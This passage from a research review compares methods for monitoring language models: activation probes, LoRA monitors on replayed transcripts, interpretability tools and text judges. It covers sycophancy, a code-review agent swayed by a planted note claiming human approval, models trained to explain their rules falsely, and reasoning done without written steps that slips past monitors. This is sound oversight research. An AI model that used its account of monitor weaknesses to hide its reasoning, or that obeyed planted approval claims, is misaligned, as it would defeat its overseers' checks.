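Lu selected these cases because the two labels conflict, but the labels usually agree. A probe that follows the model's opinion can therefore be accurate on ordinary questions, and even transfer between subjects, without detecting any errors that asking the model would not reveal. The same property would be an advantage in a lie detector, because the observer wants to know a lying model's opinion and cannot get it by asking.

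### Rereading the transcript with the same model

Oldfield and colleagues ask whether a monitor needs the activations from when the model generated its answer, or whether activations from the same model processing the transcript again would be equally useful.

They use the sycophancy task from their comparison with the logit margin, in which a monitor must tell whether a model would have judged a forum post differently without the user's hint. In every case the model gives the hinted answer as a single letter, with no written reasoning. The researchers know the correct label because they also ran each post without the hint.

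The monitor is a very small LoRA adapter. The unmodified model first processes the whole conversation and stores its intermediate results. The adapter is then switched on, and the model answers a new question, "Would the answer have changed without the hint?" Unlike a linear probe on one layer, the adapter can use stored results from every layer and token, so a poor choice of layer cannot explain a failure. To check that the adapter could detect something absent from the text, Oldfield and colleagues added or subtracted a fixed random vector in one activation, and the adapter learned to tell which they had done.

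They compared monitors trained on the original run with monitors trained on three altered versions of the transcript:

- a paraphrase, in which another language model rewrites the post in different words
- the exact text in a new format, with the whole conversation inside one user message and tags to mark who wrote what
- the exact text in its original format, after a system prompt explaining that this is a replay of an earlier conversation

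Every monitor had to predict what happened in the original run. The table gives AUROCs, with self-report and the logit margin for comparison:

| Method | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Exact text, new format | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Exact text, replay notice | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
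| Logit margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Self-report | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

The original run performed best for every model, but it never beat the strongest altered version by more than 0.014. For Gemma-4-12B, the difference was 0.004, too small to distinguish from zero.

This near-tie suggests that a developer who has the model's weights and a saved transcript could recover most of the monitor's performance later, without having stored any activations. A replay uses the same weights on the same words, so it may recompute most of what the model computed the first time. A judge built on a different model cannot do that, so it might perform worse on the same text. The study did not include such a judge.

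The paraphrase did worse partly because rewording can change the model's behaviour. In 13% to 17% of test cases, the model's answer without the hint changed after rewording, so the correct label for the paraphrase no longer matched the one the monitor had to predict.

Oldfield and colleagues also scored the trained monitors on these wording-sensitive cases alone, using the original wording. Every method did worse on them than on the other cases. The monitor with the original run had the highest average AUROC for all four models, often with a larger lead than on the full test set. This subset is the study's closest approximation to a test under distribution shift. The cases are unusual, but they come from the same collection of posts as the training data, so the results do not show whether the monitor would work on a different kind of sycophancy.

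Results on a second task suggest that the original run matters about as little there. An agent reviews a proposed code change containing a planted note that says a human has already approved it, and the monitor predicts whether the agent would have rejected the change without the note. For Qwen3-14B, the monitor's AUROC was 0.94 with the original run and 0.93 with the replay notice. The logit margin, which was strong on the forum posts, fell to 0.56. For Gemma-4-12B, the margin scored 0.82 and the monitor 0.80, a difference that could be due to chance. That experiment had less than half as much data.

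### Tools that describe activations

Probes and adapters learn from labelled examples of the behaviour they predict. Other tools produce more general descriptions of activations, for a person or another language model to interpret. These tools might reveal a cause that nobody had thought to label.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this on behaviour that models show without special training. In one example, Gemma-3-27B explains a program containing a function `randomNum(max, min)` and gets the function's range wrong in 26 of 30 responses because of the input names. When the researchers rename the inputs `a` and `b`, it makes the mistake in only 1 of 30.

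They collected 1,294 claims of this kind about Gemma, each stating that a particular edit to the prompt would substantially change how often a behaviour occurs. Claude Opus 4.8 then estimated the probability that each claim was true. It always had the transcript, and in some runs it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

- an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations
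- a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a description of an activation
- a sparse autoencoder, with a description of each active latent

The tools did not help Opus, which had an AUROC of 0.814 with the transcript alone and 0.810, 0.808 and 0.812 with the tools. They did not help GPT-5.5 either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse with the natural-language autoencoder (0.654) than without it (0.793).

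The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but not that one caused the other. Among claims where the edit changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions stated the connection explicitly in only 0.6%. They sometimes suggested a wrong cause. In one example, Gemma filled in a missing Twitch channel with "xqc", a default value it had copied from an unrelated tool in the prompt. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and Opus wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

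Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to make these predictions themselves, a variant of the comparison between self-probes and outside probes. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same claims about Qwen's behaviour, then on claims about Llama's. In both cases, the outside model predicted the behaviour as well as the model itself did. Earlier work with the same pair of models had found an advantage for self-prediction when the cause was always a planted hint. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this advantage may be fragile, or that it takes more training data to appear when the behaviour is more varied.

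The activations may still contain useful information despite these results. None of the three tools had been trained on the claims, so a probe trained on labeled claims might find what they missed. The transcript was also unusually informative, because all the causes were features of the prompt that an edit could remove.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, built a test in which the observer can learn much less from the transcript. They trained 720 copies of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each copy follows a hidden rule that depends on one to four of the ten. Some copies learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation, and some were not trained to explain it.

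An observer, itself a language model, sees ten of a copy's decisions and predicts the others. The table gives its accuracy in percent, depending on what else it receives:

| Additional information | No explanation trained | False explanation | True explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 75.0 | 73.0 |
| The copy's own explanation | 76.4 | 73.1 | 81.8 |
| SAE latents | 74.9 | 74.9 | 72.0 |
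| Logit lens | 74.6 | 75.5 | 72.8 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 75.5 | 70.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 77.6 | 75.8 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 78.7 | 79.4 |

The logit lens translates activations from intermediate layers into scores for words, and circuit tracing estimates how latents influence one another. When explanations were absent or false, the observer's accuracy with these tools or the SAE latents was mostly within about a point of its accuracy from the examples alone. Gradients, which measure how much a small change in each input would affect the decision, added about 3 points. Relevance patching, a refinement of the same idea, added about 4 or 5. When the explanation was true, simply reading it worked best.

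Zhong and colleagues looked at what made each tool's scores vary. For relevance patching, 56% of the variation depended on whether a piece of information was part of the hidden rule. For the logit lens, that share was 2%, while 47% depended on which piece of information it was. An activation represents a car's colour whether or not the colour matters to the decision. A gradient follows the computation from the input to the decision, so it can be used to distinguish the two cases, though it requires a backward pass through the model.

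They also prove a limit on how much any such tool can help. Let *Y* be the model's decision on a new input *X*, *D* the examples, *V* the explanation and *W* the tool's output. Then

gain in best possible accuracy ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

where *I* is the information that *W* gives about *Y* beyond everything else the observer has. If the examples and explanation already determine the decision, *I* is zero and no tool can help. But the bound permits sizeable gains from very little information. A gain of 5 percentage points requires at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats, less than a hundredth of what it takes to settle an even yes-or-no question. The bound also describes an ideal observer, whereas a real one may fail to use what the tool provides, or gain from a tool that only restates what it had overlooked.

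The hidden rules are much simpler than most behaviour of interest, and the models are small. Most of the tools failed even under these favourable conditions, which Zhong and colleagues find concerning.

### Less visible reasoning

Methods that read text have done well in many of these comparisons, but they may become less effective, because a judge loses much of its advantage if a model can solve a problem without writing down the steps. In Cooney and colleagues' study of instructed lies, the probe outperformed the judge only on models that do not write out their reasoning.

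The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before their release, has found that models are increasingly able to reason without writing it out. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

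The trend may continue as models improve. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), an OpenAI study, links better pretraining and some architectural changes to stronger reasoning without written steps. It also finds that reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what their written reasoning contains.

A probe can read activations even when a model writes no reasoning, so probes could become more valuable as written reasoning disappears. Oldfield and colleagues' experiments offer early evidence about this case, because their models wrote no reasoning. Self-report was weak and the trained monitors were strong, but monitoring a replay of the transcript through the same model worked almost as well as monitoring the original run. The models only had to choose between two letters, though. After a long task with many steps of unwritten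 reasoning, a replay might recover less of the original computation, or a monitor might find less of it in either run.
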